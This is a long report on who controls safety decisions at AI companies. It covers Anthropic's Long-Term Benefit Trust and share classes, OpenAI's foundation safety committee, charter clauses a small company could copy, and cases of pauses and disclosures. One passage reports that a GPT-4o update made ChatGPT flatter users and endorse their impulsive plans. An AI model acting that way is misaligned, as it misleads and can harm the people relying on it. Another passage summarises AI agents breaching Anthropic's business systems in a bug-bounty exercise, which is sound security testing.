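The founders, investors and suppliers who could end a pause at the example company all have money at stake in it. A company can also give some power over safety to people who will not profit from its shares, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. A nonprofit appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and one of the nonprofit's committees can stop the release of a model.

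To judge either design, a reader needs to know who appoints these outsiders, what they can order the company to do, what information they can get, and who can overrule them.

### How an outside body gets a vote

Under Delaware law, stockholders elect directors, so an outside body normally needs its own share to have a dependable say in elections. The charter can create a class with a single share that elects certain directors but carries no right to dividends or sale proceeds. The holder can be a nonprofit or a trust, in which trustees manage property for a stated purpose.

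Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust power over safety in 2023 by creating Class T stock for the trust at the close of its Series C round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit when their decisions could have consequences far beyond Anthropic. The company designed the trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic.

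The trust gained power in stages. The trustees were to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The board later grew to seven. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of the directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

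### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic changed its structure again when it sold shares to the public. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking stockholders to give its founders voting control over most corporate matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on October 26, described the resulting structure. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the offering, which closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

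| Class | Main holders | Share in profits | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
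| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders control the general vote, so they choose the other three directors. Amazon and Google cannot vote for these directors, although they hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock by Zinner's figures.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that most of the founders must agree on how to use the Class F votes, or those votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders can give away nearly all their ordinary stock without losing the Class F votes. The Class F share ends only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If three remained, two of them could control 50.1% of the general vote.

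*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders can name successors in confidential, ranked lists, so outsiders may not know who would come next. After the Class F share ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would stop stockholders from replacing the whole board in one year. The Class T share has no end date.

### Could Anthropic's trust stop a release?

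The trust cannot order Anthropic to withhold a model. The prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees who thought a release too dangerous would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace directors who refused.

It is not clear who at Anthropic has the final say over releasing a model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such a decision to the board. Under Delaware's default rules, managers could therefore release a model under authority delegated by the board, though the board could intervene. The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former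 White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie if the two groups had split over a release.

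Filling the seat would give the trust's directors four of the seven votes. But according to Zinner, one of the four appointments needs an additional approval. The trust may therefore be unable to gain a majority without someone else's agreement.

The trustees also need to hear about a dangerous plan in time. The charter in force before the offering required Anthropic to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. According to loops, this notice lets the trust act through its directors. An ordinary release to customers may not count as transferring a model, so the trustees might have to rely on their directors to tell them about a release.

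Anthropic's existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms that the trust can renew without limit. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on the nominating committee, so the founders can learn of a candidate early and object, but the notice does not give them a veto. The founders had more influence at the start because they helped select the first trustees. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

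### Who can change the trust's powers

Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would weaken its special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could block such an amendment. Stockholders can take away the trust's powers without its agreement only if the documents already provide another way to do so.

Anthropic planned from the beginning to let stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It said in 2023 that this would require a sufficiently large supermajority, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. It justified this by calling the trust an experiment.

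The route was hard to inspect. In the pre-offering charter, loops found a procedure for turning the Class T share into ordinary stock, but it required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. The post concluded that any way to override the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

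According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's new prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them.

| Change to the trust's powers | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Ordinary charter amendment that weakens Class T | The board, the trust, and a majority of the general vote, which the founders hold |
| Conversion of Class T under the charter before the offering | The trust, and supermajorities of several classes |
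| Overruling the trust after the offering, on Mowshowitz's reading | The founders and the employees |

An assessor should take the exact percentages from the charter, which the prospectus summarizes under "Description of Capital Stock". Who the two groups are matters as much as the percentages. Founders and employees both own stock that a long pause could make less valuable, and they work together every day. If Anthropic's employees backed their chief executive as OpenAI's did in 2023, they and the founders could formally overrule the trust without needing to threaten to leave.

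### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has wider power over the board. It has owned 26% of the company, a public benefit corporation, since the October 2025 restructuring. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general confirms the foundation can appoint and remove every director.

The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general obtained a further condition that the company's directors must consider only its mission when they decide questions of safety and security. Directors of an ordinary PBC would also have to weigh stockholders' returns.

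An internal advisory group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee doesn't have to approve the release, but it can step in to stop it. If its members received the test results only on the morning of a launch, they would have hardly any time to judge whether they should.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If they approved a launch as company directors, they might later have to decide, as foundation directors, whether to remove themselves for approving it. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that people in both roles would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has a financial stake in the company, and halting a release could reduce the value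 of that 26% holding.

OpenAI has partly separated the two boards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer, which can let him learn about a planned release in time to question it.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the outsiders? | The existing trustees | The foundation's board, which includes many company directors |
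| What can they order? | The election or removal of four of seven directors | The removal of any director, or a halt to a release |
| What can they learn? | Advance notice of certain actions, and whatever their directors tell them | What the committee receives, and what an observer hears at board meetings |
| Who can overrule them? | Founders and employees together | The foundation's board could probably replace committee members, but the company must still keep its agreement with California |

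OpenAI's committee has more power over a single release, while Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company's finances and board. OpenAI's method is more useful to a company that wants to protect one kind of decision, such as pausing a product, because it specifies which decision the committee controls. Its weakness, less independence, is also easier to fix, because a small company can choose committee members who hold no stock and do not sit on its board.

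### Do outsiders know enough to decide?

Weiss distinguishes two reasons a company might neglect safety. Its managers may see a danger and put profit first, or they may fail to see it. Replacing them with people who own no shares helps with the first problem, but can make the second worse if the newcomers understand less about the product.

The backgrounds of Anthropic's trustees give this objection some support. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's description of the trust had listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise.

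But trustees who choose directors mainly need to judge people. They can appoint a director who understands the technology, and ask for independent advice when the directors disagree. Members of a committee that can halt a release have to judge the model and its test results themselves. OpenAI's committee is better equipped for that because Kolter is a professor of machine learning, and Christiano, on the foundation's board, is a well-known AI safety researcher. Christiano was also one of Anthropic's first trustees.

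Weiss's objection about leverage applies to both companies, since investors, suppliers and staff can threaten to withdraw what each company needs. His remaining objection is that an unusual structure could frighten away investors and skilled employees. The company may then fail to build the safer product it promised, which would also hurt society. He thinks the best-known designs are too harmful to a company's prospects for most AI startups to adopt.

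Anthropic is a counterexample. It already had its trust when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, and it went public six months later. This shows that some investors will accept an independent trust at a company they badly want to own. But it is weak evidence about the example company, which has few investors to choose from. OpenAI's history supports Weiss more directly, because investors reportedly made billions of dollars in funding conditional on ending the nonprofit's control.

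Anthropic's designers have an answer to the complaint that insiders can overrule the trust, which is that trustees nobody could correct would be dangerous if they turned out to be careless or wrong. According to KSL, the prospectus says that its provisions for the loss of the Class T stock aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

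It is sensible to have a way to correct the trustees, but Anthropic could have chosen a better check on its use. Founders and employees have similar interests in the company's share price. Requiring a court, public official or other outsider to agree would make it harder to remove trustees merely because they ordered something expensive. OpenAI's agreement with California comes closer to this.

Neither design settles what counts as a public benefit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its own public benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. A company with a single product can be more exact. The example company could promise to keep its assistant off until an outside laboratory finds fewer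 than one dangerous dose recommendation in 10,000, and anyone with the results could check whether it kept the promise.

### What a small company could copy

**A safety committee with a narrow veto** is the closest equivalent to OpenAI's design. Delaware law allows only directors to serve on a board committee, but a charter can give some of the board's powers to other people. The example company's charter could create a committee made up of the independent director and two clinicians who own no stock. A hospital association could nominate the clinicians so that neither the founders nor the investors choose them.

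The committee would decide only whether the company could resume selling a product it had suspended over a risk of injury. Its veto would last up to 90 days and cost the company at most $3.6 million. The charter should entitle the committee to receive test results and injury reports within 24 hours of the managers receiving them. If a seat stayed empty for 60 days, the hospital association could fill it directly, which would avoid the kind of vacancy that weakened Anthropic's trust.

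**A golden share** is a single share that lets its holder veto a few named actions, and it need not carry any right to profits. If a patient safety charity held one in the example company, it could block the repeal of the pause policy, the loss of PBC status, or a sale to a buyer who rejected the policy, but it could not order a pause. The clause would have to cover mergers and stock conversions, because investors have lost vetoes in Delaware through both.

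The charity's own rules matter as much as the company's. As an ordinary stockholder, the charity would have no duty under corporate law to use its veto wisely. The founders should find out who runs the charity, how it makes decisions, and who would take over the share if it closed. They should also fund it several years in advance, so that it could oppose them without risking its income.

**A mission director** is a board member chosen by an outside body. That body can elect the director through a share it holds, as Anthropic's trust does, or the stockholders can promise in the voting agreement to elect its nominee.

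The mission director's power would depend on which seat they fill. If they took the example company's existing independent seat, they would decide every dispute between the founders and the investors, including disputes over salaries and sales, and investors would have good reason to resist that. If they took a new sixth seat, they could join the two founders to tie a vote three to three. A tie can keep an existing pause in place but cannot start one that needs the board's approval.

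**Steward ownership** changes the whole company by giving the votes to people who are responsible for the business and cannot sell those votes for personal gain. Most profits go back into the business or to its stated purpose. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company, put all the voting stock (2% of the shares) into a trust and gave the other 98%, which have no vote, to a nonprofit.

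Patagonia was profitable and had no venture investors waiting to sell. The example company's investors paid $40 million hoping for a large sale, and their charter vetoes would let them block a change to steward ownership. Buying them out at cost would take four times the company's cash. Steward ownership is realistic only for founders who choose it before they raise venture money and who can grow on revenue, loans or investments with limited returns.

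### What each design might cost

The next table gives rough estimates for the example company, based on three assumptions: lawyers charge $800 an hour, each design prolongs negotiations by the time shown, and new investors would otherwise invest $20 million and value the company at $100 million before their investment. The price cuts are guesses at how much each design would lower that valuation.

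| Design | Legal fees | Cash spent during the delay | Cut in valuation | Cost of that cut to existing stockholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee with a 90-day veto | $20,000 (25 hours) | $0.28 million (1 week) | 1% | $0.17 million |
| Mission director in a sixth seat | $12,000 (15 hours) | $0.28 million (1 week) | 2% | $0.34 million |
| Golden share | $48,000 (60 hours) | $0.83 million (3 weeks) | 5% | $0.87 million |
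| Steward ownership | $200,000 (250 hours) | $3.6 million (3 months) | Most venture funds would decline | Possibly the whole $20 million round |

The golden share shows how the last column works. At a pre-investment valuation of $100 million, the new investors would get 16.7% of the company for their $20 million. At $95 million, they would get 17.4%. The difference is worth about $870,000 if the company is really worth $120 million after the investment.

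For the first three designs, the delay costs far more than the legal fees. Three extra weeks of negotiation would use up more than 8% of the example company's cash. Founders can reduce this cost by bringing finished wording and a willing outside body to the first meeting about the term sheet. It would also help to ask for a few specific powers, because investors can price the right to impose a 90-day delay more easily than a general right to protect humanity.

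The best choice for the example company is probably the committee, with a golden share that protects only the committee's existence:

> After suspending a product because of a risk of injury, the company may not sell it again for 90 days unless the safety committee agrees. No one may repeal or weaken this clause, by merger or otherwise, without the Class S stockholder's consent.

Investors might accept this more readily if it took effect later, for example when 500 clinics use the assistant. Anthropic's trust also gained its board seats gradually. But the company should write this future power into the charter now, because by then later funding rounds may have left the founders without the bargaining power to get the clause.

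## What happened when companies paused, refused or disclosed

A clause shows who could make or block a safety decision, and cases where companies paused a product, turned away a customer or disclosed a flaw help show who does so in practice.

| Event | Who had the formal power | Main known pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses its chief executive, November 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Employees, Microsoft and other investors |
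| Cruise suspends its driverless cars, October 2023 | Cruise's managers and board, under General Motors' control | California's regulator |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Its managers and board | Lawsuits, regulators and legislators |
| Yara closes its therapy chatbot, 2025 | Probably its two founders | The founders' own fears |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Its managers and board | The US government |
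| Cathedral discloses access to Anthropic's systems, October 2026 | Its managers and board | None known |
| OpenAI and Anthropic restrict cryptographic findings, December 2026 | Their managers and boards | The US National Security Agency |

In the accounts below, investors mostly relied on phone calls, job offers and control over money. None of the accounts describes an investor using a protective provision or a drag-along right to settle the matter.

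### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no board seat and learned of the decision just before the public did.

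Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave. The employees also had money at stake. The venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Some investors reportedly considered suing the board, although its directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

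No court overturned the dismissal, but the directors could not have run the company without its staff. The example company's board could face a smaller version of this problem if the engineer who best understands the dosing error left with a dismissed chief executive. The directors would then need about three months to find a replacement, whatever they had decided about the pause.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, although people often describe the episode as a fight over safety. Fortune (2024) reported the firm's view that the board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

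OpenAI published only a summary of the review, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, gave a fuller account in May 2024. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, safety and trust were harder to separate than the summary suggests, because a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's reports cannot supervise safety. But nobody has shown that the directors were trying to stop a particular product, so the case is better evidence about replacing a chief executive than about pausing a release.

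The directors also weakened their own position. Good Morning America quoted the review's finding that they acted quickly and did not warn key stakeholders, make a full inquiry or let Altman respond. A board that fires a chief executive for hiding test results will need to show employees the evidence within hours, and can prepare to do so before it votes.

### Cruise under General Motors

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and several other American cities. In 2023 General Motors owned about 80% of the company, and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board. SoftBank had already sold its stake.

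On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later, Cruise suspended its driverless service everywhere.

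Cruise described the national suspension as its own choice, but did not say in its announcement whether Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, had decided alone or consulted General Motors. The suspension was voluntary only outside California, and regulators elsewhere might soon have required it too. In November, Cruise also took its supervised cars off public roads, and Vogt resigned.

General Motors could afford the pause. Cruise had lost more than $700 million in the third quarter of 2023, and General Motors put in another $850 million in June 2024. But General Motors also used its control to make Cruise smaller. Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff in December 2023, and General Motors planned to reduce Cruise's 2024 spending by about $1 billion. Cruise still had not restarted its driverless service when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing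 competition and the time and money needed to expand.

A controlling owner can therefore pay for a long pause and still decide not to bring the product back. General Motors gave commercial reasons for its decision, and outsiders cannot tell how much the crash contributed.

General Motors' control over Cruise's board did not ensure that regulators received a complete account of the crash. Cruise showed them video of it but did not clearly tell them about the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and found no evidence that managers had meant to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000.

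### Withdrawing part of a product

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its AI characters for users under 18 by November 25. In the meantime, it capped their chat at two hours a day and lowered the cap as the deadline approached. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company said minors made up less than 10% of its users.

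The company was already facing lawsuits from families, including the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with one of its characters. It said that news reports and questions from regulators had contributed to the decision. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

This case provides little evidence about venture investors, because the company had used money from its 2024 deal with Google to buy out its existing ones. The company filed for bankruptcy less than a year after it introduced the limits on minors, but it also had legal costs and other problems, so we can't attribute the bankruptcy to the limits alone.

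OpenAI reversed a product change even faster in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had made the chatbot so eager to please that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within four days. It later said that some testers had found the new version's behavior slightly off before release, but that managers had gone ahead because other tests and trial users' ratings looked good. Its explanation did not mention investors, who had little reason to object to the reversal because customers still had a working product.

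These examples suggest that if only the dose recommendations are dangerous, it would be cheaper for the example company to switch those off and leave the rest of the assistant running, or to restore an earlier version that passed its tests. Clinics would have less reason to cancel, and an investor would find it much harder to argue that the company had left its line of business. To make both options possible, the engineers need to build a separate switch for each risky feature and keep the last safe version ready.

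### Founders who closed their own chatbots

Yara AI offered a mental health support chatbot that its co-founder Joe Braidwood had trained with advice from clinicians. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that he closed it because he decided it could not safely serve people in crisis. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous" once someone truly vulnerable reaches out.

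Yara is not a clear case of a company defying venture investors, because it had few outside owners. AllMind AI's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, a summary of Lazzaro's article, describes the startup as largely self-funded on less than $1 million, with users in the low thousands. Braidwood and his co-founder, Richard Stott, ended a free service and cancelled a planned subscription. Safety may have been decisive, but the business had uncertain prospects, and the summary also lists legal liability, a ban on AI therapy in Illinois and hesitation over raising money among the reasons for closing.

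Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes a similar case. Luke Whiting and a friend had built a chatbot for entertainment. After thousands of messages, they saw that many users were suffering and that a few were talking to the bot constantly, so they shut it down. Because the project was tiny, they could act on their own judgment.

Woebot Health, a venture-backed company that had raised more than $100 million, is a closer match for the example company. It closed its therapy app in June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration. She did not say that the app, which used responses people had written in advance, had become too dangerous to offer.

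The founders who acted mainly on their own fears had little outside money. Three examples cannot establish a pattern, but one is plausible because a founder with no investors can close a company without anyone's consent. The example company would need its investors' approval.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models, including for classified work, when it asked AI companies to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that it did not want to take part in the military's operational decisions.

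The Pentagon set a deadline of February 27, 2026, and Anthropic rejected what officials called their "best and final" offer, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that could require military contractors to stop using Claude. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead, under terms that its CEO, Sam Altman, said also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

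The standard clauses would let Anthropic's managers refuse these terms without investors' consent, subject to the board, and that seems to be what happened.

Investors still made their views known. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives, and other investors had approached people they knew in the Trump administration. The investors wanted a settlement that would avoid a ban on all military contractors using Claude. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials, but others thought he could not give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his position.

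Mathews (2026) interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it hurt the business. Anthropic had about 270 investors besides its largest ones, so six interviews are weak evidence of what the group as a whole thought. Small holders also had little influence.

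Amazon's position mattered more because it supplied Anthropic with computing power as well as money. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth. Several other investors stayed silent in public, but one told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, so silence did not always mean disapproval. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia objected to such designations in a letter to the Pentagon that did not name Anthropic.

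The contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Business customers provided about 80% of revenue, or around $15 billion a year at March's sales rate. Only some of those customers worked for the military, but the refusal put far more than one contract at risk. Founders who want to refuse a powerful customer should estimate what else that customer could take away.

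Anthropic sued over two designations that the Pentagon had made under different laws, as its appeal brief explains (Anthropic, 2026). The two cases have had opposite results so far.

| Law | Court | Rulings | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal trial court in California | Blocked the designation temporarily in March; ruled for Anthropic in August | Still in effect in late September |
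| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | Refused to suspend the designation in April; upheld it 2–1 on September 25 | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it and had given no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

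Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the Washington court left the other designation in place in April, even though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that in September the majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to doubt whether the military could depend on Claude, given the limits Anthropic had built into it and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers.

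As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

Anthropic did lose the Pentagon as a customer. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, according to Fortune (2026). But investors kept putting money in, and Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. This is good evidence that a refusal doesn't necessarily drive investors away from a company whose sales are growing very fast, though the example company could not count on its investors being as patient.

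The accounts of investor pressure all date from the first week of March and rely heavily on unnamed sources. They describe conversations, but no vote, veto or threat to withhold money. Investors may have taken stronger action later or in private.

### Cathedral's disclosure about Anthropic

Many companies run bug bounty programs, which pay outside researchers to report security flaws under agreed rules. In October 2026, Cathedral, a young security company, used Anthropic's program to show how its AI agents could get into Anthropic's internal business systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of The Washington Post's reporting, describes Cathedral's draft report and Anthropic's reply.

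The agents exploited weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its systems, but said they had not seen customers' conversations with Claude, model weights or the code of its AI systems. It closed the routes they had used and told federal officials.

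*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) was among the articles that led with Cathedral's most striking figure. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report at the Post's request, thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

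Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty program's terms, not disclosing everything it had done, and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. A company that wants to publish what it finds in someone else's system should therefore keep full logs and read the program's confidentiality terms before it starts.

Cathedral's managers had a commercial reason to publish. *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* (Constantin, 2026) describes Cathedral as a business that builds offensive and defensive cyber tools for the US military. A successful intrusion into a famous AI company advertises those tools. The case therefore doesn't show how investors would react if a company wanted to publish a flaw in its own product.

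The investors' interests may still have been mixed. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital led Cathedral's round and both took board seats, according to 中财网's *前DOGE团队AI军事网络初创估值14亿美元* (2026). The Financial Times had reported in January that Sequoia also planned a large investment in Anthropic. A fund with money in both companies could gain from the publicity at one and lose at the other. Cathedral went ahead with the disclosure, and there is no public account of whether either fund's director discussed it.

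### When the government wants a finding kept quiet

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it.

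The companies issued a joint statement on December 5. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other laboratories and countries could make the same discoveries.

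The agency reportedly made a request, so the companies kept the formal power to decide. They could have had good reasons of their own to restrict access, since publishing an attack before anyone has a defense can do great harm. It is unclear from the joint statement how much the request influenced them, or whether investors had a view.

The example company is unlikely to break widely used encryption, but it could find a serious flaw that officials ask it to keep secret for a time. If a side letter promises one fund early notice of every "material security issue", the company would have to either break that promise or refuse the officials' request. Its founders should add an exception to the side letter for findings that a government agency has asked the company to restrict.

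### What investors may know before users do

Uber's handling of a 2016 data breach, when it was a private company with venture investors, shows how disclosure can depend on who is in charge. Hackers took data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and did not tell the affected users or the regulator that was already investigating its security.

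Investors forced out Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in June 2017 over other scandals. His successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, learned of the breach that autumn and made it public in November. Uber had told SoftBank, which was negotiating a large investment, weeks earlier, and said it had a duty to inform a potential investor.

So investors learned of the breach before the people whose data was stolen. But managers, not investors, are known to have hidden it, and the investors' decision to replace the chief executive helped make it public. The power to dismiss a founder can make disclosure either more or less likely. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of crimes connected with the concealment.

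### Why most disputes stay private

If an investor persuaded a company not to publish a flaw, outsiders would probably never learn of the investor's role. Boards keep their minutes confidential, investors and managers both benefit from appearing united, and the people the flaw endangered may not know it exists. The company might also fix the flaw quietly, leaving nobody with an obvious reason to sue.

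The public learns about pressure inside startups largely from people who lost money. The details of the Trados managers' payments became public because a common stockholder sued, and the court published its opinion eight years after the sale. An engineer who loses an argument about a release date normally has no comparable legal claim.

Employees may also have a financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity if they criticized the company. After reporters published the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity and would release former employees from the promise not to criticize it. Such agreements can keep a dispute hidden even if no investor asked for them.

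These gaps make the known cases unrepresentative. Those cases involve famous companies, public accidents or founders who chose to explain themselves. They would not include a pause that the board ended after one phone call from a fund, or one that investors quietly helped to pay for.

The most useful thing an assessor can ask a company is when it last delayed a release for safety, who was told, and how long the delay lasted. The assessor should ask the head of safety and an investor director separately, then compare their answers with the board's minutes and the release records. If the company has never delayed a release for safety, its clauses are untested, and the assessor has to rely on reading them closely.

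## A complete reading of one term sheet

An assessor who has only the documents can ask six questions about every safety decision: who makes it, who can veto it, who can replace the person who made it, who can withhold money, who can sell the company, and what the law has already settled.

At the example company, the answers come from seven clauses.

| Clause | What the term sheet provides |
|---|---|
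| Board | Two founders, one of them the chief executive; two investor directors; one independent chosen by the other four |
| Protective provisions | NVCA's model list, with a $1 million limit on borrowing; holders of a majority of the preferred stock give consent |
| Investor director's approval | At least one investor director must approve leaving the current line of business |
| Liquidation preference | 1x non-participating, or $40 million |
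| Drag-along right | Holders of a majority of the preferred stock can force a sale of shares; neither the board nor the common stockholders need to approve |
| Milestone payment | $10 million if version 2 launches by the end of month 6 |
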